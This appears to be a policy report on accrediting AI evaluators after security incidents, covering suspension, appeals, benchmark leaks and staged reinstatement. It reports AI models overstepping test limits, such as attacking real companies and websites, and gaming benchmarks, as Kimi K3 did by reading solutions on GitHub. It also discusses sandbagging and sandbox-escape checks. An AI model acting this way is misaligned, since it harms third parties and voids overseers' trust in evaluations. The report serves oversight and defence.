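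Investigators should also ask why the transfer was possible. Moving 410 gigabytes in ten hours takes about 91 megabits per second, a speed that an ordinary office connection can provide. If traffic leaving those servers had been limited to 10 megabits per second, the theft would have taken almost four days, and someone might have noticed on Monday, before most of the file had been copied. A simple condition like this can give an evaluator more time to detect a theft, but one that wanted to hold weights again would need a stronger control.

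### Notice, reasons and appeal

Suspension can ruin a small evaluator, so the evaluator needs to know the case against it and have a chance to answer. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors in an audit, without undue influence over its conclusions, and accreditors should give evaluators the same opportunities under the same limit.

Under its 2021 standard, WADA must give a laboratory written notice of the reasons, terms and length of a restriction or suspension. The decision takes effect as soon as the laboratory receives it. Revocation takes effect after a month, during which the laboratory stays suspended. The laboratory has 21 days to appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which is separate from WADA.

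WADA can also impose a provisional suspension while disciplinary proceedings continue. The laboratory can't appeal the suspension, but the proceedings should take place within 45 days. That is too long for AI testing, because 45 days include about 32 working days, and an evaluator could miss an entire 20-day test before anyone heard its case. Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model.

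An AI accreditor could give the evaluator the evidence within two working days of a provisional suspension, allow five more for a reply, and decide by the tenth working day whether to continue the suspension. The evaluator could then have 21 days to bring a full appeal. The suspension would normally stay in force during the appeal, but the evaluator should be able to ask immediately for a narrower one. An appeal panel may not know within two weeks who was at fault, but it can often tell whether the evaluator's work on public models uses a separate network and so could be left out of the suspension.

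WADA's revised *International Standard for Laboratories*, drafted to apply from 1 January 2027, adds that a laboratory facing a discretionary suspension can ask to meet the expert group and present evidence of its repairs. If the repairs are satisfactory, the group can't recommend suspension. This rule rewards quick repairs and would suit most faults in AI evaluators' test environments. It would be too generous after deception, because technical repairs can't correct that.

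#### Who hears the appeal

The people who investigated an incident shouldn't also decide the appeal. The US government recently had to apply this principle to individuals' security clearances. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026) reports that T. Elliot Gaiser, an assistant attorney general, classed the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency as an investigating body in a legal opinion of 11 May. An executive order requires that people who face the loss of a clearance be able to appear before an authority other than the investigating body, so the opinion effectively ended the agency's own hearings.

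The opinion interprets an order about individuals and doesn't bind an accreditor of companies. But the reason for the rule applies to companies too, because investigators who have spent weeks building a case will find it hard to admit a mistake. An AI appeal panel could include a security specialist, a lawyer and someone with experience of model testing. None of them should work for an affected developer or for an evaluator that might take over the suspended work.

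### What to publish

WADA announces a change in a laboratory's status on its website as soon as it has told the laboratory. Under the 2021 rules, it also publishes the terms and length of the restriction and the nature of the failure, and updates the entry when the restriction ends. A register for AI evaluators should work in much the same way. Developers need this information to choose an evaluator, and readers of a safety report need it to check whether its author was allowed to do the work.

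Each entry should give the evaluator's status, its exact scope, the date of any change, a short reason, the date of the next review and whether any suspension is provisional. "Scope reduced: no cyber tests on machines connected to the internet, pending a check of network controls" is much more informative than "suspended following a security incident", and does less unnecessary damage.

The accreditor shouldn't describe a flaw that other evaluators have yet to repair, or reveal that a developer has an unreleased model. It can publish the restriction immediately and add the technical explanation later. The register should list conditions that change what an evaluator can do, but not instructions such as where to put its alarms. It should also leave out access pauses with no finding of fault, because evaluators would stop asking for precautions if they expected every one to be publicised. Every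 affected developer must still be told of the pause.

### When a developer wants to drop a critical evaluator

A developer can use a genuine incident as an excuse to get rid of an evaluator that has embarrassed it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator in that position might soften a report long before receiving an open threat.

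A graded decision makes such abuse easier to see. Suppose the accreditor finds that an evaluator's transcript store is unsafe and removes the evaluator's permission to store sensitive data. If the developer then cancels all of the evaluator's work, including tests on the developer's own premises with nothing stored elsewhere, the security finding explains only part of the cancellation. Under a blanket suspension, the developer could have attributed the whole cancellation to the finding.

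The accreditor should ask the developer for written reasons and compare them with what its own investigation found, how the developer treated other contractors with similar faults, and whether the evaluator had recently delivered an unwelcome result. Timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation, because a busy evaluator will often have delivered an unwelcome result in the previous month, and a careless evaluator may find it convenient to allege retaliation.

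Few remedies exist if a developer's reasons for dropping an evaluator look false. The accreditor could publish a statement that the evaluator's status did not require the cancellation. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Those terms could also require the developer to replace a dropped evaluator with one accredited for the same work. The replacement should receive the first evaluator's unresolved findings, so that the developer still has to answer any criticism it wanted to escape.

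Rival evaluators also have a motive to file complaints, since they could win work that way, and a developer that funds the accreditor could privately press for a harsh decision. The accreditor should disclose who funds it and who made each complaint, except where a whistleblower needs protection.

### Who should judge a government institute

AISI poses a different problem because it belongs to a government department that is also responsible for promoting the technology industry. If that department decided whether AISI could continue a dangerous test, it would be judging itself. UKAS is a separate company, but the government appoints it as the national accreditation body, so suspending a government institute would be awkward for it.

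To avoid a similar conflict, WADA requires its laboratories to control their own budgets, staff and testing, and doesn't let them be subject to a sports ministry or another government body responsible for sporting performance. Applied literally to AI, the rule could disqualify AISI. That would be a mistake, because anti-doping laboratories don't need classified knowledge, but government AI institutes can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators rarely see.

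It is better for an outside body to decide AISI's status. METR has the technical skill to establish the facts of AISI's July incident and could do so, but it shouldn't decide AISI's status, because it works with some of the same developers and might one day want AISI's support. That decision could go to a small panel that includes people with security clearances and an assessor from another country's accreditor, but nobody from AISI's parent department. The panel would use the same decision table and register that apply to private evaluators, and could report classified details to a parliamentary committee in private.

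The panel would need a way to stop a test quickly. Private evaluators usually have to worry that a developer will cut them off too readily, but a developer may be too slow to cut off AISI because it could hesitate to disable the keys of a government that regulates it. The panel should therefore be able to request the pause itself, so that the developer doesn't have to choose between letting an unsafe test continue and offending the government.

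## Replacing leaked tests and rechecking earlier results

Someone has to recheck an evaluator's earlier results separately from the accreditor's decision on its status. That decision controls who can run the next test, but it doesn't settle whether the earlier results are right, and people may still be relying on them. An evaluator could lose its accreditation for storing transcripts carelessly even though every score it published was correct. Another could keep its accreditation after publishing a report that used tasks whose answers were on a public website.

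### What can make an old result unreliable

A test result can be unreliable if the model or its developer knew the tasks in advance, if someone altered the evidence, or if the test did not run under the conditions stated in the report. Which of these problems to suspect depends largely on the type of security incident.

| Incident | Tasks known in advance? | Evidence altered? | Stated conditions met? | Effect on scores |
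|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a key to public models | No | No | Yes | None |
| An intruder copies transcripts | Only by models that train or take the test later | Not if the intruder could only read them | Yes | Old scores stand, but the tasks may be unusable |
| An answer key appears online | Possibly, by any model that trains or takes the test later | No | Yes | Later scores are doubtful |
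| An intruder can edit the results database | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | Doubtful until someone compares the data with a safe copy |
| The test machine has an unintended internet connection | Yes, if the answers are online | Unlikely | No | Depends on how the model used the connection |

A leak can't help a model that had already finished training and taken the test, so the score recorded in a stolen transcript usually remains valid. But the evaluator shouldn't give the same task to the next model, because the transcript contains the task and often a working solution.

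Leaked answers normally make a model look more capable than it is. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this produces a false alarm, which may delay a release but doesn't endanger anyone. Leaked behaviour tests are more worrying, because a model trained on the exact scenarios in a deception test may behave well in those and badly elsewhere, and the evaluator will report that it is safe. A developer that knew the tasks in a capability test could also train its model to fail them. When time is short, the accreditor should first recheck the results that suggested a model was safe.

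An unintended internet connection can make a model's score too low or too high. In the four runs at Irregular in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, the model first had difficulty reaching its simulated target, according to Anthropic. Those runs may understate its ability, because it spent its effort on the wrong machines. In August 2026 the opposite happened to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, during a cybersecurity test by a firm called Frontier Security. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the model found that it could reach GitHub, copied the test's public repository and read the solutions. The model hacked nobody (The Next Web, 2026), and the incident was minor compared with the others in 2026, but the score was worthless as a measure of skill.

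### The order of work

The procedure below is a proposal. The evaluator can do most of the work, but the accreditor should check it, and another evaluator should do the rerun if there is any suspicion of dishonesty.

1. Date the earliest possible exposure.
2. List the affected tasks and every report that used them.
3. Mark those reports as under review.
4. Rerun the tests on fresh tasks.
5. Confirm, correct or withdraw each report.

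The exposure could have begun as early as the last time anyone showed that the control worked, which may be months before the discovery. The evaluator then needs to know when each model last trained on new data, including any fine-tuning after its main training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI testing, recommends recording the time between a test's release and the model's training cutoff. Secret tests may have been exposed even earlier if the evaluator works through an API, because every run sends the tasks to the developer's servers. Unless the developer has agreed not to keep or train on them, the exposure may have begun the first time the evaluator ran the test.

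A report should carry the "under review" label within days, before anyone knows whether its conclusions still hold. The evaluator can remove an unnecessary label later, but a reader who relies on a wrong score in the meantime may make a decision that is hard to reverse. The label should give the reason for the doubt, which can be as brief as "A quarter of the tasks may have been public since March," without revealing where to find them.

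For the rerun, suppose a test has 120 tasks, and 30 of them were in a folder that became public in March. A model that finished training in June solved 27 of the 30 exposed tasks and 45 of the other 90, for a total of 72.

| How the evaluator treats the 30 exposed tasks | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as before | 72 ÷ 120 | 60% |
| Counts them all as wrong | 45 ÷ 120 | 37.5% |
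| Leaves them out | 45 ÷ 90 | 50% |
| Replaces them with 30 fresh tasks, of which the model solves 16 | 61 ÷ 120 | About 51% |

If the leak could only have raised the score, the score without it would have been between 37.5% and 60%. If the report concluded that the model was below a danger threshold of 65%, the evaluator can confirm that conclusion and correct the score without the fresh tasks. If the threshold was 55%, the score could have been on either side of it, so the evaluator needs the fresh tasks.

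Fresh tasks may be easier or harder than the ones they replace. To check, the evaluator can give both sets to an older model that finished training before the leak. If the older model does about equally well on both, the new score is comparable with the old one. All this requires the developer to keep the tested models available, so contracts should require this for as long as anyone relies on the report. If a tested model no longer exists, the evaluator can publish the range, or withdraw the report if the range is too wide to support its conclusion.

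### Finding out whether a model has seen the tasks

The most convincing evidence that a test has leaked is a model writing out tasks that were not in its input. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for this in four base models, which have been through the broad first stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 public tests, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted another task as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the reference answer, and neither had been in its input.

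Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a typo in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. The researchers then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked task marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 tests fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%.

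The recalculated scores are deliberately harsh and don't measure how much the leak helped. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, ERNIE's score fell from 100% to 3.7% because it had reproduced all but six of them. It solved those six, so it may be very good at programming, or it may have seen them too, and the old results aren't enough to determine which. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the published figures imply that ERNIE solved about 92% of the problems it reproduced and about 86% of the rest, yet its recalculated score was 17%. An evaluator should publish such a score only as a lower limit, and use new tasks to get a corrected one.

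Models with later training usually stop after answering, so an evaluator may have to look for subtler signs. In the same study, researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. On 34 of 66 tasks, it listed rules that seemed to come from the hidden grading scripts, compared with 6 of 66 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts. The model may have guessed some of the rules, such as the ranges of the four voices in a choir, which are in many music textbooks, so the increase between versions is better evidence than any single example.

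#### Why rewording the tasks isn't enough

Rewording leaked tasks is faster and cheaper than writing new ones. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested how much a model still benefits from a leak after the tasks are reworded. It used 2,048 small database and programming tasks, each with four possible answers. A private list determined which answer was right, so a model could not work it out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each of two open models, giving each version the answers to a different half of the tasks. Singh could then compare results on the same task with and without the leak.

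Training models on the answers raised their accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. After Singh reworded the tasks, the gain was almost unchanged, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. It was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when the layout of the data or the programming interface changed as well. Replacement tasks therefore need different answers as well as different words. The tasks were artificial, the models were fairly small and the training repeated each answer record 32 times, so the size of the gain doesn't carry over to real tests and an accreditor can't use it to correct a suspect score.

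Rewording is more useful for detecting leaks. A model that does much better on the original wording than on a new one may have memorised the original. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tried this method on models with known leaks. On one test, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version because rewording had made the questions harder, so evaluators need a clean model for comparison. The method also failed when the reworded version had leaked, so evaluators have to guard rewordings as carefully as the originals.

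#### What a clean result is worth

Other methods look for statistical traces, such as a model's unusual confidence about a task's wording, but they are not yet dependable. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three of them on 25 models in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, and the methods gave the right outcome in 201 of 335 cases (60%). The method that worked best on small tests needs a comparison set of similar tasks that the model has certainly never seen.

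An evaluator can prepare for a leak by writing more tasks than it needs and keeping a random subset in reserve on a separate system. If the tasks in use leak, the reserve can serve as the comparison set or as the fresh tasks. Once the evaluator has sent those reserve tasks to a developer's servers, it needs a new reserve.

Even a sound method can miss a leak if the test is small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest share of leaked tasks that an audit would probably notice:

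smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 ÷ (separation × √number of tasks)

The separation is the average difference between seen and unseen tasks on the detector's scale, measured in standard deviations. The constant corresponds to an 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With a separation of 1, an audit of 100 tasks would probably detect a leak only if at least 25% of the tasks had leaked. With 1,000 tasks, the figure is about 8%. If the separation is 0.5, both figures double. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula's sample sizes are unreliable when they are small, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

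The number of tasks an auditor needs also depends on what the auditor can access. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) found that 50 to 100 tasks were enough when the auditor could read the probabilities behind a model's outputs. When the correct answers are hidden, the available method only checks whether the model's answers are consistent, and it needed about 1,000 tasks. Few evaluators of long, difficult tasks will have that many.

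A model that recites secret tasks has almost certainly seen them, but a statistical audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that it hasn't. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data are still the most reliable basis for saying that a test is clean. After a leak, the accreditor should ask the developer to search its training data for the exposed tasks. The evaluator would normally refuse to hand tasks over, but it loses little by sharing ones that have already leaked. A match would show that the test is contaminated. If the developer finds none, the accreditor should ask what it searched for, because a search for exact wording would miss a paraphrase.

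### What a sample of transcripts can miss

Reviewers will often want to read only a sample of transcripts, but a small sample can miss every run in which something went wrong. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006. If each transcript had had a 1% chance of being reviewed, the chance of missing all six would have been 0.99⁶, or about 94%.

| Chance that a reviewer reads each transcript | Transcripts to read, roughly | Chance of missing all six |
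|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,400 | 94% |
| 10% | 14,000 | 53% |
| 39% | 55,000 | 5% |
| 100% | 141,000 | 0%, if the reviewer recognises them |

Sampling works much better for faults that many runs share. If a wrong network setting had affected 2% of the runs, a random sample of 1,400 would almost certainly include some of them. The reviewer would have to check the network settings of each sampled run, however, because the model may have done nothing unusual in most runs with an open connection. A sensible reviewer would therefore sample runs to find the faulty configuration, then search every run that used it.

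Reading every transcript on the list still isn't enough if the list is incomplete. Anthropic missed the fourth incident because, to disclose quickly, it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. An accreditor should ask for a second record to check the list against, such as the developer's log of how often each evaluator queried its models. It should also let the reviewer look beyond the suspected dates. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR's investigation can include transcripts from outside the dates of the known incidents.

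### Records that make old runs traceable

A search by configuration is possible only if someone recorded the configuration. The dated "receipt" that SC Media proposes for each run would list:

- the version of the test environment
- the network policy in effect
- the permitted targets
- the model and its safeguard settings
- whether other customers shared the environment
- where the evaluator keeps the evidence

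The network policy "in effect" is the hardest item to record correctly. At Irregular, everyone believed the machines were offline, so a record copied from the intended settings would have repeated the mistake. A short program can produce a better record by trying to reach an outside address at the start of every run and saving the result. This check would have exposed an open connection on the first day.

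To make later tampering visible, the evaluator can also calculate a short code, called a hash, from each transcript. The hash changes if anyone alters even one character. The evaluator can give it to the developer or the accreditor when the run ends without revealing what the transcript contains, and anyone can later check the transcript against it.

Contracts need to give developers the right to use these records. SC Media reports that most contracts require notice only when an incident affects the customer's own data, credentials or test. The article recommends that they also cover faults in any shared environment used for the customer's runs, and that customers be able to require the evaluator to identify which past runs used the faulty configuration. For frontier evaluators, the accreditor should have this right too, since a developer might prefer not to know that a favourable result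 is unsound. Five working days seems a reasonable deadline for listing the affected runs if the records exist. If they don't, SC Media warns that old logs may have expired and the evaluator may have to reconstruct its history by hand.

### The CREST exam leak

CREST, a British non-profit, accredits companies that do penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) and examines the testers. In August 2020, exam notes appeared on GitHub and Dropbox in files with the branding of NCC Group, a large member company. The case closely resembles a leaked AI test because it cast doubt on both future exams and the qualifications of past candidates.

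CREST's first response was too confident. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* reports that a spokesperson said the leak did not affect the integrity of current exams. CREST then told members that it had already retired the leaked material between June 2018 and July 2020, according to Vumetric (2020). Vumetric's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020) reports that more files emerged within days and that CREST suspended two exams for up to a month while it reviewed their contents. Suspending the exams was the right decision because CREST could stop using doubtful questions without knowing who had benefited.

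The look-back review took a year. Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* reports that an investigator with no previous connection to the industry examined about 400 files, found 25 of concern and interviewed 22 people. CREST concluded that the breaches dated from 2012 to 2014, at least six years before anyone posted the files that started the inquiry, so a review that began with the posting date would have checked the wrong candidates. CREST imposed new security and process requirements on NCC Group but did not expel it. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* reports that nobody identified who posted the files.

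CREST found no anomalies suggesting that candidates had gained from the leak, and let the old results stand. That conclusion may well be correct, but outsiders can't judge it. According to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021), CREST published its own report but kept the investigator's full report confidential because it contained information given in confidence. An AI accreditor could protect its witnesses and still publish how many past results it had checked, how it checked them, and how large an advantage its method could have detected. It would also have to work much faster, because the developer may have replaced the model within a year.

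### What happens to existing certificates

The EU's AI Act deals with the same problem when a notified body, which issues certificates, loses its designation. *Article 36* requires the national authority to assess the effect on existing certificates and report within three months. Not every certificate is cancelled, because the outcome depends on the certificate and on the type of decision.

| Situation | What happens to the certificate |
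|---|---|
| The body issued it "unduly" | The authority requires the body to suspend or withdraw it |
| The certificate is otherwise sound, and the designation is suspended or restricted | It stays valid if, within a month, the authority confirms that there is no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and sets a timetable for repairs. It can also stay valid if the body issues no related certificates in the meantime and a capable body monitors the existing ones |
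| The certificate is otherwise sound, and the authority has withdrawn the designation | It stays valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that there is no risk and another notified body takes responsibility and completes an assessment within 12 months. Extensions are possible |

Separating unsound certificates from the rest is worth copying, although the article doesn't define "unduly issued". For AI tests, it could mean that advance knowledge of the tasks, altered evidence or wrong test conditions could have changed the report's conclusion.

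The EU's Common Criteria scheme for secure devices comes closer to the procedure an AI accreditor needs. Once the national authority has identified the affected certificates, Article 31 (EUR-Lex, 2025) requires it to notify their holders and, where necessary, request new tests from the same laboratory or one better placed to do them. The certification body then either leaves each certificate unchanged or withdraws it, and can issue a new one. Article 40 makes this practical by requiring laboratories to keep their records for at least five years after a certificate is withdrawn.

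Neither scheme fully fits AI evaluation. Withdrawing a certificate has an immediate effect because the certificate allows a company to sell a product. An evaluation report is evidence for a release decision that the developer has usually already made, so withdrawing it doesn't change the model or take it off the market. The accreditor should therefore send every correction to the developer and to any regulator that received the original report, and ask the developer to state in writing whether it would have made the same decision. If the corrected result puts the model above a danger threshold in the developer's own safety framework, the developer should apply the safeguards required at that level, or restrict access to the model until it can.

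## Restoring status and scope

If the accreditor doesn't state its conditions in advance, whether an evaluator can resume suspended or removed work may depend on how much time has passed or how persuasive the evaluator is. The main support for the procedure proposed below comes from a voting-machine laboratory and an Army laboratory that regained their recognition in stages or after a witnessed test.

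### What the evaluator has to show

Before it returns to the affected work, an evaluator should show that:

1. it has established the cause
2. it has repaired the control that failed
3. someone else has tested the repair
4. it has looked for similar weaknesses in the rest of its work
5. it has told everyone affected

An explanation of the cause should account for every known incident, including those discovered later. Irregular's claim that a single scenario was at fault is easy to check, because if it is right, no other scenario should have had an open connection. If missing logs make the cause impossible to establish, the evaluator can replace the whole suspect system instead of repairing the part it thinks failed.

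Whoever tests the repair should not have designed it or stand to lose money if it fails. An accreditor could still use tests by the evaluator's own consultant, such as Calif for METR, if the accreditor repeated a sample of them.

The search for similar weaknesses should go beyond the exact fault. Outsiders had attacked METR's own systems, but METR also made an initial scan of its evaluations for models that had hacked third parties, and reported no evidence of any. For the last condition, the evaluator can give the accreditor a dated list of the people it contacted. The accreditor should call a few of them and ask the evaluator what it did about anyone it couldn't reach.

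### Four grades of evidence

An evaluator can support each of these claims with a promise, a document, a demonstration or a period of observed operation. The table applies these four grades of evidence to one repair, a spending limit on every access key.

| Evidence | What the accreditor sees | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The evaluator says it will set limits | Whether it will |
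| Document | A written policy and a list of keys with their limits | Whether the list is complete and the limits work |
| Demonstration | An assessor picks ten keys and tries to overspend on each | Whether staff will set limits on new keys next month |
| Observed operation | Three months of records in which every new key had a limit from its first day | Whether the limits will survive a change of staff or systems |

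Much of what Irregular published in August belongs in the first row. It said it was putting new protocols in place and planned an open white paper on best practice for cyber evaluations, including standards for internet access. No published version is known. Epoch AI's proposed minimum standards are useful, but they come from one organisation and are not an industry standard.

#### SysTest Labs

SysTest Labs, a Denver company, tested voting machines for US elections. It needed accreditation from two federal bodies: the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), part of the standards agency NIST, and the Election Assistance Commission (EAC). In August 2008 NVLAP raised concerns that SysTest had not properly documented and validated its test methods, that unqualified people were running tests, and that staff had given manufacturers improper assurances about the results.

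In October an eight-person team watched SysTest at work. The testers appeared to be running the tests for the first time, and three test methods failed. SysTest says it sent NVLAP a package of revised procedures on 27 October. NVLAP suspended SysTest the next day.

NIST's *NVLAP Suspends Accreditation of SysTest Labs 10-28-08* (2008) set out how SysTest could regain its accreditation. SysTest first had to submit documents showing that it had corrected the faults. Assessors would return only after that, to watch it test, interview its staff and gather other evidence. NVLAP also found that a staff quiz was not an adequate response to the improper assurances.

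Five assessors visited in February 2009. According to NIST's *Reinstatement of Accreditation of SysTest Labs, Incorporated* (2009), they watched tests, and SysTest answered each of the three concerns. NVLAP reinstated it on 26 February, 121 days after the suspension. NVLAP saw the new test methods in use, but to resolve the concern about improper assurances it accepted ethics training and a signed statement from staff, which is little more than a promise. That may have been enough because nobody had alleged a breach of ethics. It would not be enough from an evaluator whose staff had left a sensitive key on a personal server.

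The EAC's process is the better model for a written repair plan. The EAC's *Suspension of Accreditation* (2008) required SysTest to list each failing, the steps to correct it, the people and resources for each step, and the completion dates. SysTest also had to send progress reports and certify in writing when it had finished. The EAC approved the plan on 19 November and lifted its own suspension on 5 March. Two other EAC rules would also suit AI evaluators: the EAC refused to accept any test SysTest performed during the suspension, and it told SysTest to record the suspension in later test reports.

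SysTest complained that NVLAP's assessors disagreed about the requirements and had admitted that other laboratories had similar difficulties. The EAC did not consider the complaint, because under its rules the only question was whether NVLAP had suspended the company. If SysTest was right, it had to meet a standard that nobody had clearly defined. An AI accreditor can reduce this risk by writing each condition for restoring accreditation as a test with a stated pass mark.

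Neither body required a period of observed operation before SysTest returned. The EAC visited again in May, when the accreditation was due for renewal. Hancock (2009), in *Recommendation for EAC Laboratory Accreditation*, reported no failures to meet the requirements and made five recommendations for improvement. That is mildly reassuring, but the visit reviewed policies and procedures. In addition, SysTest's problem was competence rather than security, so the case supports witnessed testing more than any particular length of suspension.

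### What a SOC 2 report shows

Evaluators will often offer a SOC 2 report as evidence of security. A Type I report, like METR's, covers only the design of the controls on one date and does not show that they worked over time.

METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) describes its controls as of 1 August 2025, although the auditor signed it on 16 December. The auditor concluded that the controls would give reasonable assurance of security if they operated effectively. The report covers METR's main evaluation platform and excludes developer sandboxes, non-production accounts and the controls at Amazon, which hosts the platform. The personal server behind the March theft was almost certainly outside the report's scope.

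The report is still useful to an accreditor because it contains commitments it can check. For example, METR says that it removes departing employees' access within three days. The accreditor can ask when the last ten employees left and when each one's access was removed. It might also decide that three days is too long for anyone who could use a model without safeguards.

A Type II report gives evidence of how controls operated over a period. Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report* explains that the auditor randomly samples occasions when staff should have used a control, and that the organisation can't choose the samples. *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, advises new clients to begin with Type I and move to Type II in the next audit period. After an incident, the accreditor should check that the period began after the repair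 and that the audit included the control that failed. If the report covers the wrong system, an afternoon spent testing the right one would be more useful, even if the report is clean.

### Why an incident-free period proves little

Observed operation is the highest grade of evidence only if someone observes the control itself. Waiting to see whether another incident happens is a weak test when incidents are rare.

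Suppose an evaluator's failure rate was *p* per run before a repair, and it has since completed *n* runs without a failure. If the repair did nothing, the chance of that record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*.

| Earlier failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10 in 122, as in AISI's July test | About 35 |
| 1 in 10,000, the upper limit that Irregular gave | About 30,000 |
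| 6 in 141,006, from Anthropic's first search | About 70,000 |

This assumes the runs are independent and as demanding as the earlier ones. Even so, an evaluator like Irregular could run tests for weeks after a useless repair without incident.

Testing the control itself is much quicker, for example with a network check at the start of every run. The accreditor can test monitoring by planting suspicious activity. A monitor that catches only 80% of such activity has about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of catching all 20 planted cases. A monitor that catches 90% would pass about 12% of the time, so more sensitive work may justify more trials.

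### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

Before external cyber tests resumed in August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- **Isolation by default.** Tests run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, with the API keys stored outside the sandbox. The evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
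- **Checks before each engagement.** The model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. The evaluator also confirms that the task is solvable.
- **Explicit limits.** Every prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. It gives these as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", and not as claims that there is no internet access.
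- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that has the scope of the test follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator will try to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside its scope.

These practices closely address the open connection at Irregular and the impossible-looking tasks at AISI. But Anthropic wrote the conditions itself and reports no independent check that evaluators comply, so an accreditor would have only the evaluators' promises to rely on. It would have stronger evidence if it asked for the results of each sandbox check.

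Anthropic also let testing resume before its investigation was complete. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that METR's independent review was still only planned at that point. Resuming early is defensible for offline tests, because a sealed machine limits what a model can do regardless of why it misbehaves. It is harder to defend for tests with internet access, which depend on predicting how the model will behave and stopping it in time.

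The conditions have two gaps that an accreditor should fill. They don't require evaluators to check that a fictional target's name doesn't belong to a real website, though Irregular says such checks are needed before each run. They also don't apply to customers using models with the usual safeguards. At Trajectory Labs, agents running with those safeguards attacked a real website, so the accreditor should apply the conditions to any test that encourages a model to break rules or get around obstacles.

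In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before reuse. But human reviewers dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. When certifying an evaluator, an accreditor should therefore re-examine a random sample of the alerts that the evaluator has dismissed.

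### The Army laboratory's return

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, studies some of the most dangerous known pathogens. In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended its registration to work with pathogens and toxins on a federal control list. The U.S. Army (2020) traces many of the problems to the failure of a steam sterilisation plant, which forced the laboratory to treat its wastewater with a new chemical system.

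The faults went beyond equipment. WFMD's *USAMRIID To Resume Partial Research At Its Labs* mentions staff who didn't follow procedures and a lack of periodic recertification and training. According to Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020), the CDC found that a researcher had propped open a door that should have stayed sealed during the removal of biohazardous waste, which could have exposed unprotected people nearby. The Army says employees were never at risk, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

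In November the CDC inspected the laboratory again and partly lifted the suspension. For the next four months, Army leaders and the CDC had to approve each set of studies. After another site visit, the CDC fully restored the registration in a letter dated 27 March 2020, about eight months after suspending it. Work on the new coronavirus continued throughout because the virus was not on the control list.

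Roll Call reports that the CDC allowed the laboratory's most high-risk work to resume case by case. The laboratory did not have to start with its least dangerous work. An AI accreditor could also approve work case by case when a model is close to release and only the suspended evaluator can run an important test. However, approving each engagement takes a lot of the accreditor's time. The second approval should come from someone more independent of the evaluator than the Army was of its own laboratory.

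### A staged return for an invented evaluator

Suppose a thief steals a key to an unreleased model without safeguards from an evaluator with 20 employees. The key was in a store that held the keys for all the evaluator's work, so the accreditor suspends the whole accreditation on 1 March 2027. Over the next four weeks, the evaluator replaces the store and every key, searches its other systems, and notifies the developers. An outside tester tries to extract a key from the new store and fails. The accreditor then restores the accreditation in three stages.

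| Stage | Permitted work | Exit test | Earliest exit date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 29 March | Public models with their usual safeguards, with a spending limit on every key | An assessor secretly misuses keys 20 times, and staff detect and revoke every one within an hour. A search finds no keys outside the store | 26 April |
| 2, from 26 April | Unreleased models with safeguards on, using developer-controlled systems; no transcripts kept | The evaluator completes two evaluations, its access records match the developer's, and an assessor fails to export a dummy transcript | 7 June |
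| 3, from 7 June | Models without safeguards, on developer-controlled systems with no internet connection; the accreditor approves each engagement | A network check before every run finds no route out, live monitoring stops all 20 planted out-of-scope actions, and every key expires when its engagement ends | 6 September |

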